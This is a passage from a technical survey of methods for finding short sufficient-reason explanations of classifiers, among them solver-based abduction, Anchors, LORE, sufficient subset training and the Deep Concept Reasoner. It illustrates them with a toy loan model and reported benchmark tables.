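| Concept freed | Remaining rule | Applicants who fit it | Refused applicant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b AND c | 111, 011 | 011 | keep a |
| b | a AND c | 111, 101 | none | delete b |
| c | a | 111, 110, 101, 100 | 100 | keep c |

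The result is a AND c. With the order a, c, b, the algorithm deletes c, then has to keep b, and returns a AND b.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing features separately, as LENp does with b and c, never justifies freeing several together, because two features can each be irrelevant alone but matter jointly. The deletion algorithm avoids this error because it tests c after removing b.

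In the loan model, deleting literals in any order also removes every misleading one. Gaining a guarantor never turns an approval into a refusal, so if a rule containing NOT c guarantees approval, the same rule without NOT c does too.

When concepts interact, a literal that counts against the prediction can still be necessary to guarantee it. The previous section's two drugs help separately but are dangerous together. If the model predicts recovery unless a patient takes both, then for a patient on neither drug, deletion removes NOT drug 1 but keeps NOT drug 2. Without NOT drug 2, the rule would also cover patients on both drugs, who get the opposite prediction. The rule is correct, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the second drug is harmful by itself.

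### From decision diagrams to solvers

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduced prime-implicant explanations for classifiers that calculate the probability of a class from a set of features. The method first converts the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and always reaches the same answer as the classifier, because reasons are much easier to compute from the diagram.

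One of their examples is a classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, applying for the first time, passing the entrance exam and a good grade average. The probabilities that they list for all 16 possible applicants imply three subset-minimal reasons for admitting a student who has all four:

- work experience AND good grades
- first application AND exam passed AND good grades
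- work experience AND first application AND exam passed

A deletion algorithm could return any of these, depending on the order, and two of the three are longer than necessary.

The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) avoids building one by describing the model itself as a set of constraints, which works for any model that a solver's language can express. For example, linear inequalities and an on/off variable for each neuron describe a ReLU network exactly. To test a literal, the method leaves it out and adds the constraint that the prediction must differ from the original one. If the constraints have no solution, the remaining literals still guarantee the prediction, so the method removes the literal for good. Shortening a rule with m literals this way takes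 m calls to the solver.

Deletion doesn't guarantee a cardinality-minimal reason, so Ignatiev and colleagues give a second algorithm that builds the rule up from nothing. Whenever a candidate fails, the solver supplies a counterexample, and the rule must contain at least one of the literals that the counterexample violates. The next candidate is the smallest set of literals that satisfies all the conditions so far. For applicant 111, one possible run is:

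| Candidate | Refused applicant who fits it | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| no literals | 000 | include a, b or c |
| a | 100 | include b or c |
| b | 011 | include a |
| a AND b | none | stop |

Every candidate is as short as the conditions allow, so no shorter rule can guarantee the prediction. But in the worst case, the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features, and Ignatiev and colleagues consider subset-minimal reasons a more practical goal.

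### Network sizes and running times

Solver calls are slow on large networks. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, avoid many of them with interval arithmetic. When they let a feature vary, they calculate the range of each neuron, layer by layer, up to the outputs. In their example, a network with one output per class gives the input (0.7, 0.2) scores of 1.4 and 0.4. If the second feature varies between 0.2 and 0.5, the first output stays between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges don't overlap, so the network always predicts the first class, and the second feature can be dropped from the rule without a solver call.

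The computed ranges are sometimes wider than the true ones. With the first feature free instead, the ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the prediction is guaranteed. The method then calls the solver, but uses the ranges to simplify its constraints. For example, a neuron whose range lies entirely above zero is always on, so it no longer needs a yes/no variable.

Gomes and colleagues tested networks with 3 to 8 layers and 3 to 16 neurons per layer on a laptop. They report total times, which work out per explanation as follows:

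| Data | Features | Network | Original solver method | With bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar signals | 60 | 3 layers of 4 neurons | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Digits, small images | 64 | 6 layers of 12 neurons | 19.5 s | 2.1 s |
| Digits, larger images | 784 | 4 layers of 8 neurons | 73 s | 122 s |
| Digits, larger images | 784 | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 459 s | 126 s |

The extra calculation takes more time than it saves on the smallest networks, but it saves time overall on the deeper ones. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) found a similar pattern in *Slice and Explain* when they split a feature's range into parts and simplified the network for each part. This cut the time by up to about 40% for some deeper networks but often slowed down small ones. Both techniques keep the full guarantee.

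These results concern speed only. Bound propagation returns the same rules as the original method, and Gomes and colleagues don't report how long the rules are.

Boumazouza and colleagues do report lengths, for larger networks and with a weaker guarantee. Their rules only have to hold for small changes to an image, of at most 0.05 per pixel for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Their method, FAME, calculates a joint bound for a whole group of pixels, which makes it safe to free the group in one step. An exact solver-based method, VERIX+, then removes whatever else it can. The table compares this combination with VERIX+ alone, giving the average number of pixels in a reason and the time per image:

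| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels; 14 s | 224 pixels; 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels; 57 s | 114 pixels; 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels; 56 s | 333 pixels; 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels; 185 s | 322 pixels; 138 s |

Both columns contain subset-minimal reasons, so the differences in length come from the order in which each method removed pixels. For the convolutional digit network, the better order shortened the reason by 46 pixels out of 160. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their reasons as consistently smaller, but for the fully connected traffic-sign network they were larger. They also note that choosing a good order in advance is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

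When the guarantee covers only small changes to an image, and no such change can alter the prediction, the smallest sufficient reason is the empty set, which explains nothing. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore averaged only over images where a small change could alter the prediction.

None of these experiments used a LEN, which should be easier. The bird network has 108 concepts instead of 784 pixels, and a class often retains only a few of them. With ten retained concepts, a program could run the network on all 1,024 combinations of 0 and 1. That check would miss scores between 0 and 1, and it would leave the masked concepts at their current values although they still affect the output. A solver could cover the intermediate scores and other values of the masked concepts if the network's activations are piecewise linear, like ReLU.

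Running the deletion algorithm on the LEN's existing class rule would be a shortcut, but the guarantee would then apply to the rule, and to the network only as far as it agrees with the rule.

### Sufficient reasons made of concepts

A person cannot read a reason made of 114 pixels as a rule. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) computed reasons made of concepts for three standard image classifiers: ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP. ResNet18 and VGG19 have 18 and 19 layers and far more neurons than the networks in the solver experiments, and they do not take concepts as inputs.

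The team used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to find a direction for each concept in a network's internal representation. They could then erase a concept by removing its direction. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts they erase. Typical reasons were "harbour" for a ship and "forest" for a deer.

The lists contained 150 to 300 concepts. The fastest combinations of search and erasure methods took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images, or less than a second per image, while some slower ones exceeded a ten-hour limit. Most reasons had eight concepts or fewer, and reasons with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones.

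Short reasons were not always informative. For cars in ResNet18, one of the two most common reasons under one erasure method was a negative score for "flight". So a minimal rule can still consist entirely of something being absent, like the negations in the rules for Stack Overflow questions.

With 300 concepts, an exact check could require up to 2^300 combinations of erasures. Canizales and colleagues make the check fast by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original one. They can then check a proposed reason in a single run, by erasing every concept outside it and seeing whether the prediction stays the same. They tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another. The prediction stayed the same in between 53% and 99% of these checks, depending on the network and the group of images, so the reasons are likely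 to hold but are not guaranteed to.

A test that only erases concepts also never adds a missing one. It would return an empty rule for the refused applicant 100, because removing the verified income doesn't change the refusal. The true reason is NOT b AND NOT c, since either long employment or a guarantor would have secured the loan.

### Why the smallest local reason is so hard to find

Bassan, Amir and Katz compared the difficulty of these tasks for three kinds of model. A *global* sufficient reason is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input. "Fast" in the table means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model:

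| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a local reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest local reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a global reason | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest global reason | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For a coNP-complete task, one counterexample refutes a proposed reason, but confirming a correct one requires showing that no counterexample exists. No algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete task is believed to be harder still, because it involves searching through possible sets of features and, for each set, searching for an input that breaks the guarantee.

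Most methods for neural networks therefore compute only subset-minimal reasons, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes. The deletion algorithm still has to solve a coNP-complete problem, but only once per feature.

Linear models are easy because each feature contributes separately to the score. The bank's graded score from the previous section, 2a + b + c − 2.5, is 1.5 for applicant 111 and has to stay positive. In the worst case, freeing a lowers the score by 2 points, and freeing b or c lowers it by 1 point each. Starting with the features that lower the score least, we can free b or c but not both, so the smallest reason has two literals. The same idea extends to neural additive models, which run a separate small network on each feature and add up the results. For these, the number of solver queries needed to find a smallest reason grows only linearly.

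A neural network's smallest global reason is easier to find than a smallest local one because a model has only one subset-minimal global reason. Suppose S and T are global reasons, and take any two inputs x and y that agree on the features S and T share. Then some input z agrees with x on S and with y on T. Since S is sufficient, x and z get the same prediction, and since T is sufficient, so do z and y. The shared features alone therefore determine the prediction, so any two global reasons can be reduced to their overlap.

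The deletion algorithm therefore reaches the same global reason regardless of the order in which it considers the features, and that reason is the smallest. It contains exactly the features that are indispensable for at least one input. In the loan model, these are a, b and c. Applicant 110 would lose the loan without b, applicant 101 would lose it without c, and both would lose it without a.

A global sufficient reason is a set of features, such as the facts {a, b, c} that the bank needs to decide every case. A DNF rule, such as (a AND b) OR (a AND c), also states which values lead to approval. Finding the smallest global reason can therefore show that a concept is irrelevant to the whole class, but it doesn't shorten a class rule if every concept in the rule is needed for some case.

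For decision trees and some other models that allow fast checks, even the smallest local reason can be computed in practice. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) show in *EXPLAINER* that a polynomial number of calls to a logic solver is enough.

### Many reasons of the same length

Local reasons are not unique in this way. If a model approves anyone who meets at least five of ten criteria, an applicant who meets all ten has 252 smallest reasons, one for each set of five criteria. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that in the worst case the number of smallest reasons grows almost as fast as the number of subsets of features.

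Canizales and colleagues encountered this with real networks. When VGG19 misclassified satellite pictures of lakes as pasture, one search method found an average of more than 10,000 reasons per image. Each reason's guarantee holds, but presenting only one hides the others. Applicant 111 might read "approved because of a verified income and a guarantor" and wrongly conclude that they would lose the loan without the guarantor.

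One answer is to let users state which explanations they prefer, as Ignatiev and colleagues do. A bank, for example, could start by trying to delete the facts that applicants can't change. If the order of deletion is fixed, the same model and input always give the same rule, though retraining the model can change it. Another answer is to summarise the reasons over many inputs. In most of the image groups that Canizales and colleagues studied, every image had at least one reason from a set of ten or fewer.

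A third possibility is to report the features that appear in every reason. For applicant 111, the only such feature is a. These are the features that LENp keeps with yes/no outputs, and finding them is much easier than finding a smallest reason.

### Impossible inputs make reasons longer

A strict guarantee has to hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur. Suppose that a network calls a picture even if it contains more even digits than odd ones. For a picture of a 4, the reason must then exclude all the odd digits:

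four AND NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine

Five of the six literals are there only to exclude pictures that show a 4 together with another digit.

Gorji and Rubin's remedy is to restrict the guarantee to inputs that can occur. In a solver, this takes one more constraint, that exactly one digit is true. If the deletion algorithm then tries to delete the negations first, it removes all nine, because "four" already implies them, and the remaining rule is "four".

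The order still matters. If the algorithm starts with "four", it deletes that literal, because the nine negations leave 4 as the only possible digit. It then deletes the negations of the other even digits and keeps these:

NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine

This is the same rule the mu network gave for even numbers. It is subset-minimal but five times as long as necessary. Restricting the domain therefore helps most when combined with a search for the smallest reason, or at least with a deletion order that starts with absences.

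Under constraints, the smallest global reason is also no longer guaranteed to be unique. The proof above relies on an input z that mixes values from x and y, and the constraints may rule that input out. For example, if applicants have a verified income exactly when they have a tax record, either fact can replace the other, so the loan model has two smallest global reasons.

Someone also has to know the constraints. "One digit per picture" is obvious, but nobody has a complete list of the impossible combinations of 108 bird attributes. If a constraint is wrong, the rule can fail on a real bird that the solver treated as impossible.

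### Guarantees that hold most of the time

A rule can be shorter if it allows a few exceptions. Bassan, Amir and Katz measure how close a set of features comes to a full guarantee by its *completion count*, the share of possible values for the other features that leave the prediction unchanged. For applicant 111, the rule *a* has a completion count of 3/4, because three of the four applicants with a verified income get the loan. A bank that required a completion count of at least 70% could give this one-literal rule, but a bank that required 90% would need two literals.

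The count treats all combinations as equally common, but some are more common than others among real applicants. If almost everyone with a verified income also has long employment or a guarantor, the rule a is nearly always right. Koriche and Bounia's local score, described in the first section, accounts for this by drawing the other applicants at random from the population. It also reduces the problem of impossible inputs, because combinations that never occur have zero probability.

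Shorter rules of this kind are not easier to compute. Calculating the completion count exactly for a neural network means counting all the inputs that keep the prediction, which is believed to be much harder than looking for a single exception. Bassan and colleagues' 2026 paper on unifying formal explanations cites a proof that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, whereas finding a strict one is fast.

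Adding a literal that is true of an applicant can lower the probability of approval. If all eight applicants are equally common, the bank approves 3/8 of them. NOT c is true of the approved applicant 110, but the bank approves only 1/4 of the applicants who fit it. Under a strict guarantee, a literal that can't be removed now can't be removed later either, so one pass through the rule is enough. With probabilities, removing two literals together can work even when removing either one alone fails, so a single pass can stop too early.

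Anchors estimates the probability from random samples, which requires neither an exact count nor access to the network's weights.

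## How do methods that treat the model as a black box keep rules short?

Black-box methods search for a separate rule for each input, so the rule can leave out conditions that matter only for other members of the class. They use only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, not its weights, so they can explain any classifier, including a random forest or a LEN. Two well-known examples are Anchors, which adds conditions until the rule is nearly always right, and LORE, which takes the rule from a small decision tree.

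### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, judge a rule by its precision and its coverage. *Precision* is the probability that an input that fits the rule gets the same prediction as the original input x:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), for random inputs z that fit rule A

*Coverage* is the probability that a random input fits the rule at all:

coverage(A) = P(z fits A), for random inputs z

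An *anchor* is a rule that is true of x and has precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Their program can only estimate precision from samples, so they require the rule to reach the threshold with probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is 5%. Among the rules that pass, they prefer the one with the highest coverage. This favours short rules, because an extra condition can never raise coverage.

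The random inputs are altered versions of real data. For tables, the program keeps the features in the rule fixed and copies the rest from another row. For text, it replaces the other words with similar ones of the same part of speech. For images, it lays a different picture over the remaining patches.

### The search for an anchor

The search builds rules up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty rule, which fits every input.
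2. Extend each current rule by one condition that is true of x. Discard any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far.
3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates from samples, and keep the ten best.
4. If a candidate passes the 95% test and has higher coverage than the best anchor so far, record it as the new best.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates remain.

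Testing every candidate on the same number of samples would be wasteful if the number were large and unreliable if it were small. A rule with a precision of only 75% has a 5.6% chance of being right on all ten of ten samples. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an algorithm for *multi-armed bandits*, a type of problem named after slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm directs new samples to the candidates that are hardest to rank, and stops when any remaining error in the ranking is probably below ten percentage points.

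The search always ends, because a rule that fixes every feature of x has perfect precision. Each explanation took Ribeiro and colleagues a few seconds to a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) saves time by reusing and adapting earlier rules.

### Anchors on the loan model

Suppose that each concept in the loan model, a AND (b OR c), is true half the time, independently of the others. For applicant 111, the possible rules are:

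| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 37.5% | 100% |
| a | 75% | 50% |
| b | 50% | 50% |
| c | 50% | 50% |
| a AND b | 100% | 25% |
| a AND c | 100% | 25% |
| b AND c | 50% | 25% |

No single condition reaches 95%, so the search tries pairs. `a AND b` and `a AND c` both pass, and adding a third condition would only reduce coverage. Since the two anchors are equally good, the order of the candidates or a small sampling error determines which one the applicant sees.

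For applicant 110, NOT c is also a candidate, but adding it to the rule a lowers the precision from 75% to 50%. Anchors leaves out this misleading literal and returns a AND b. Over all eight applicants, its rules total 12 literals, which is the minimum and half as many as in the original LEN rules.

The result depends on how common each concept is. If 90% of applicants have long employment and 60% have a guarantor, the rule a alone has a precision of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 96%. Anchors would accept this rule, although it also covers applicant 100, whom the bank refuses. With a 99% threshold, Anchors would add the second condition again.

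### Does Anchors report only what is present?

Jain and colleagues claim that Anchors reports only what is present, which is true for text and images. For a text, the candidate conditions are the words it contains, so the anchor for "This movie is not bad" can be "not" AND "bad", but it can't include a missing word. For an image, the candidate conditions are patches of the original picture.

The claim is false for tables, where "no" and zero are ordinary values. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts whether former prisoners will be rearrested. One anchor for "not rearrested" is no prior convictions, no prison violations, and a crime that was not against property. A LEN's concepts also form a table, so running Anchors on them could produce negations. For applicant 100, Anchors would return NOT b AND NOT c.

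Anchors also tends to avoid words that count against the prediction. *A Sea of Words* (2022) analyses a version that checks every possible rule and finds that, for linear text classifiers, it selects the words with the largest positive weights, adjusted for how rare each word is. Experiments on neural networks gave a similar result, with the model's sensitivity to each word in place of the word's weight.

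### LORE's local decision tree

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE, which works in four steps:

1. Generate about 1,000 artificial neighbours of the input, half with the same decision and half with the opposite one.
2. Fit a decision tree to the neighbours, using the model's decisions as labels.
3. Follow the input's path through the tree and join the conditions on it with AND. This is the rule.
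4. Find the branches that lead to the opposite decision, and keep those with the fewest conditions that the input violates. These are the *counterfactual* rules, which describe changes that would reverse the decision.

A genetic algorithm generates the neighbours. It starts with copies of the input, swaps feature values between them and changes some values at random. Over ten generations, it keeps the copies with the highest scores. To find neighbours with the same decision, it scores each copy z by

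I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. The score rewards copies that get the same decision and stay close to the input, but penalises exact duplicates. For the other half, the first term rewards the opposite decision.

In an example from the paper, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The applicant's path through the decision tree gives the rule "age at most 25 AND clerk AND income at most 900". Four other branches lead to approval. The applicant violates one condition on two of them and two conditions on the others, so LORE reports only the two nearest, which require an income above 900 or a different job.

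### Unneeded conditions on the path

LORE has no precision threshold, so the length of a rule depends on the local decision tree. Guidotti and colleagues found that the local trees had an average depth between 4 and 5 on their three datasets, while a single tree for all the test inputs had a depth of 6 to 12. On a German credit dataset, the average rule had 2.2 conditions.

A path can still contain the same kind of noise as a LEN rule. Suppose that a tree for the loan model tests a, then b, then c:

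| Applicant | Original LEN rule | Anchors | Path through the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | a AND b AND c | a AND b, or a AND c | a AND b |
| 110 | a AND b AND NOT c | a AND b | a AND b |
| 101 | a AND NOT b AND c | a AND c | a AND NOT b AND c |

Applicant 101 gets the misleading NOT b because the tree tests b before c. Testing c first would give applicant 110 a misleading NOT c. No single tree can give both applicants their short rules, because a tree's branches never overlap and the rules a AND b and a AND c both cover applicant 111. LORE fits a new tree for each input, so it could find a better order each time, but it does not check the path for unneeded conditions.

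The counterfactual rules partly make up for this. For applicant 101, they show that losing either the verified income or the guarantor would lead to a refusal. Neither rule requires a change to b, which suggests that NOT b did not contribute to the approval.

*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) describes LORE's rules as overcomplicated and attributes this to the way LORE builds its tree greedily, one test at a time. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) found that LORE's published code occasionally returned no counterfactual rule and could produce impossible rules that put an input in two mutually exclusive categories.

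LORE's rule also describes the tree rather than the model. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) similarly use decision trees as stand-ins for other models, and point out that the explanations depend on how faithfully the tree imitates the model. Their tool lets users add background knowledge as constraints, which could rule out some impossible combinations.

### Inputs near a boundary and rare classes

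Anchors grow long when almost any change to the input would change the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues show this with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one man, the model gave a probability of 57%, barely enough for "yes". His anchor had nine conditions, out of twelve features in the data:

United States AND low capital loss AND white AND husband AND married AND aged 29 to 37 AND male AND high-school graduate AND blue-collar job

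The rule's length correctly indicates that the prediction is fragile, but it applies to very few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's feature scores may be more useful in such cases.

Some of the conditions look redundant, since a husband is already married and male. They may result from how Anchors samples tabular data. If the search fixes only "husband" and copies the other features from an unmarried woman's row, the model has to classify a contradictory set of features. Its predictions on such inputs could make "married" and "male" necessary to reach 95%.

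Rare classes also need long anchors, because the precision of the empty rule equals the class's share of the random inputs. Suppose a class requires ten independent concepts, each true half the time, so that only about 0.1% of inputs belong to it. A rule with nine of the concepts has a precision of only 50%, so the anchor needs all ten, and none of them is noise.

When one class is very common, an anchor may need no conditions at all. If a bank approves 96% of applicants, for example, the empty rule already meets the definition of an anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this in their experiments on tabular data by training the models on balanced versions of the data.

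### Measured length, precision and coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors with one to five conditions in their study with human participants. They also tested anchors for three types of model on three datasets, about income, rearrest and loans. Average precision on new data ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. Precision can fall slightly below the 95% threshold because the search measures it on altered inputs. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% for a neural network on the rearrest data to 28.6% for a logistic regression on the loan data.

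A later comparison covers ten tables and three other datasets, including images and text, with four types of model. In it, Guidotti, in *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models*, presents a stabilised LORE that generates five sets of neighbours, fits a tree to each and merges the five trees. Another variant uses the five trees to relabel the neighbours, then fits one final tree to all of them:

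| Method | Conditions per rule | Precision | Coverage | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.95 | 0.912 | 0.284 | 0.651 |
| LORE | 4.92 | 0.993 | 0.492 | 0.259 |
| Stabilised LORE, merged trees | 3.99 | 0.772 | 0.742 | 0.107 |
| Stabilised LORE, one final tree | 5.11 | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.107 |

The last column gives the largest difference between the features in the rules from five runs on the same input. A value of 0 means every run used the same features.

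Merging the trees shortened the rules by about one condition compared with LORE, but more than a fifth of the neighbours that fit a merged rule got a different prediction. The variant with one final tree produced slightly longer rules than LORE, but it was just as repeatable as the merged version and kept its high precision, so the loss of precision probably comes from the merging step.

Some rules are also much longer than average. The standard deviation for Anchors was 8.2 conditions, well above its mean. The precision and coverage figures are only roughly comparable across methods, because each method's scores come from its own set of neighbours.

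### Different rules for the same input

Both methods use random samples, so repeating the explanation can change the rule even if the model and the input stay the same. In their 2018 paper, Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times per input and measured the overlap between the rules by the Jaccard coefficient. This divides the number of features that two rules share by the number that appear in either:

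| Data | Model | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| German credit | Support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Reoffending risk | Neural network | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending risk | Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Income | Neural network | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Income | Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.67 |

LORE was more repeatable in every case, though sometimes only marginally, and neither method came close to a perfect score of 1. LORE's own developers ran both this comparison and the later one.

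Correct rules can still have a low score. For loan applicant 111, the rules (a AND b) and (a AND c) are both correct, but they share only one of three features, so their coefficient is 1/3. An applicant who receives both rules could reasonably wonder which one explains the decision.

The precision threshold causes another kind of instability, because a small change in the input can move a rule's precision from just below 95% to just above it. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) tested a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". When a review contained enough copies of "very", "good" alone became a sufficient anchor.

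Suppose each word has a 50% chance of surviving the random replacements. At least one of four copies of "very" then survives 93.75% of the time, and at least one of five survives 96.9% of the time. With four copies, the anchor must include "very" to reach 95%, but with five it can leave the word out, even though the classifier ignores how often the word occurs.

### What the remaining 5% allows

A rule with 95% precision can have exceptions, so two anchors with opposite predictions can both apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, and suggested raising the precision threshold if it happened. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on tabular data and checked all the anchors for the validation data for such conflicts. Conflicts appeared for every combination of dataset and model, least often for random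 forests and most often for logistic regression.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a more general limit. If a decision tree can be arbitrarily deep, an anchor with less than perfect precision is uninformative, because the tree can do anything and still meet the required precision. Anchors are informative if their precision is 100% or the tree's depth is limited. This is a worst-case result, but it means a short anchor is reliable only if the model is also fairly simple.

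### One search per input or one set per class

Anchors and LORE can leave the guarantor out of one applicant's rule and long employment out of another's, whereas a LEN uses the same set of concepts for a whole class.

Each search takes time. The stabilised LORE with merged trees needed more than five minutes per explanation on average, although Guidotti notes that parallel computing could speed it up. A LEN can produce a local rule after a single run of the network.

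Ciravegna and colleagues classify Anchors and LORE as purely local methods. Merging their rules into a global explanation requires a separate algorithm, such as GLocalX (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021).

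## Can a network be trained to give short rules?

Training can make a network mark only a few features as the basis for a prediction, but it can't guarantee that those features are enough to determine the prediction. Some networks that learn rules during training produce rules as long as the full conjunctions of a LEN.

### Marking a sufficient set of features

Even approximating the size of a finished network's smallest sufficient reason is intractable, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They therefore train the network to mark the features itself, a method they call *sufficient subset training* (SST):

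1. The network gives its usual class scores, plus a number between 0 and 1 for every input feature.
2. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the explanation, S.
3. A second input keeps the values of the features in S and replaces all the others. It goes through the same network.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with three parts:

L = L_pred + λ × L_faith + ξ × L_card

L_pred penalises wrong predictions. L_faith penalises the network if it gives the second input a different class from the first. L_card is the sum of the numbers from step 1, so it penalises large sets. Without L_card, the network could mark every feature, since the full set is always sufficient. The user balances the three terms with λ and ξ.

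The meaning of "sufficient" depends on how step 3 replaces the other features. Bassan and colleagues use fixed values (baseline masking), random values (probabilistic masking), or the most damaging small changes that an attack can find (robust masking). In the loan model, a AND (b OR c), the corresponding shortest explanations would be:

| Values of the other concepts | Applicant 111, approved | Applicant 100, refused |
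|---|---|---|
| All false | a AND b, or a AND c | no literals |
| Random, with the same decision at least 70% of the time | a | NOT b, or NOT c |
| Any values | a AND b, or a AND c | NOT b AND NOT c |

The fixed baseline explains nothing about the refusal, because the bank also refuses an applicant for whom every concept is false.

### How small and how reliable the sets are

Bassan and colleagues compared SST with Anchors and SIS, which both search for sufficient subsets after training. The next table shows the average share of the image included in the explanation, and the share of test images for which the explanation remained sufficient under an attack.

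| Data | SST | Anchors | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.4%; 99.3% | 9.0%; 97.5% | 2.4%; 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13.0%; 90.4% | 20.9%; 86.5% | 0.9%; 84.6% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 0.5%; 80.9% | 20.3%; 88.9% | 0.2%; 77.3% |

In a 784-pixel digit image, 1.4% is about 11 pixels. SST needs no search, so an explanation took a fraction of a millisecond, compared with about two minutes for Anchors and more than four minutes for SIS on ImageNet. However, training takes about twice as much computation, and more with robust masking. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on the digits but fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

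Training for sufficiency does not guarantee it on new inputs. In the table, nearly one in five of SST's explanations failed on ImageNet. Even an explanation that passed may be insufficient, because an attack can miss a counterexample that a solver would find.

The comparison also uses different networks, since Anchors and SIS explained networks with ordinary training. Robust masking resembles adversarial training, which makes a network's predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. Such a network needs fewer fixed pixels to keep its prediction, so part of SST's advantage may come from the network rather than from a better choice of pixels.

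With random masking, SST marked only about five pixels per digit, and these were sufficient 99.1% of the time. A person could hardly recognise a digit from five pixels surrounded by random noise. The network may have learned to use the marked pixels as a code, for example by marking a particular group of pixels whenever the digit is a 3. The three loss terms don't prevent this. With a black background instead of noise, SST marked about 186 pixels.

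On text, SST's explanations were much longer. For film reviews, it marked 29% of the words when a neutral token replaced the rest, and 50% when random words did. Anchors marked about 1% of the words, but its explanations preserved the prediction in only 40% of cases with the neutral token and 89% with random words, compared with 98% and 96% for SST. Increasing ξ would shorten SST's explanations, but they would probably preserve the prediction less often.

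### Composing a rule for every input

The features that SST marks form a readable rule only if they are concepts. The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2023, works with concepts from the start. For example, it describes a banana as NOT round AND yellow.

DCR represents each concept by its score and by an *embedding*, a list of numbers with additional information about the concept in the current input. For each class, the two small networks that decide a concept's relevance, r, and its sign take this embedding as input. The prediction is the truth value of the resulting rule:

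prediction = the smallest value of max(1 − rⱼ, ℓⱼ) over all concepts j

Here ℓⱼ is the degree to which the chosen literal is true of the input. A concept with a relevance of 0 contributes 1, so it can't lower the result. Since the network predicts by evaluating the rule, the rule and the prediction almost always agree. After rounding to true and false, the rules that Barbiero and colleagues checked disagreed with the network at most 0.02% of the time.

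Rules can contain misleading literals despite this agreement. Every relevant literal in a rule for the predicted class must match the input, so a rule for the C# question could contain NOT C#. Only the relevance network can remove that literal, by marking the concept as irrelevant.

DCR has no penalty for long rules. Instead, its concepts compete for relevance:

rⱼ = σ(γⱼ − τ × average of all γ)

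Each γⱼ is the logarithm of a softmax score, so it is never positive, and σ is the sigmoid function. The user sets τ, and higher values keep more concepts. When the values of γ vary in a typical way, τ = 1 keeps about half of the concepts.

Barbiero and colleagues used τ = 100 on five datasets with 2 to 30 concepts each. By their formula, this setting keeps every concept. With k concepts, every γⱼ is at least the sum of all the γ values, which is k times their average. The expression in brackets is therefore at least (100 − k) times the absolute value of the average. This is positive for any k below 100, so every relevance is above 0.5.

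The published rules for one artificial dataset fit this calculation. Each example has three independent hidden numbers, and the three concepts record whether each number is positive. The class depends only on the sum of the first two numbers, but every published rule includes all three concepts.

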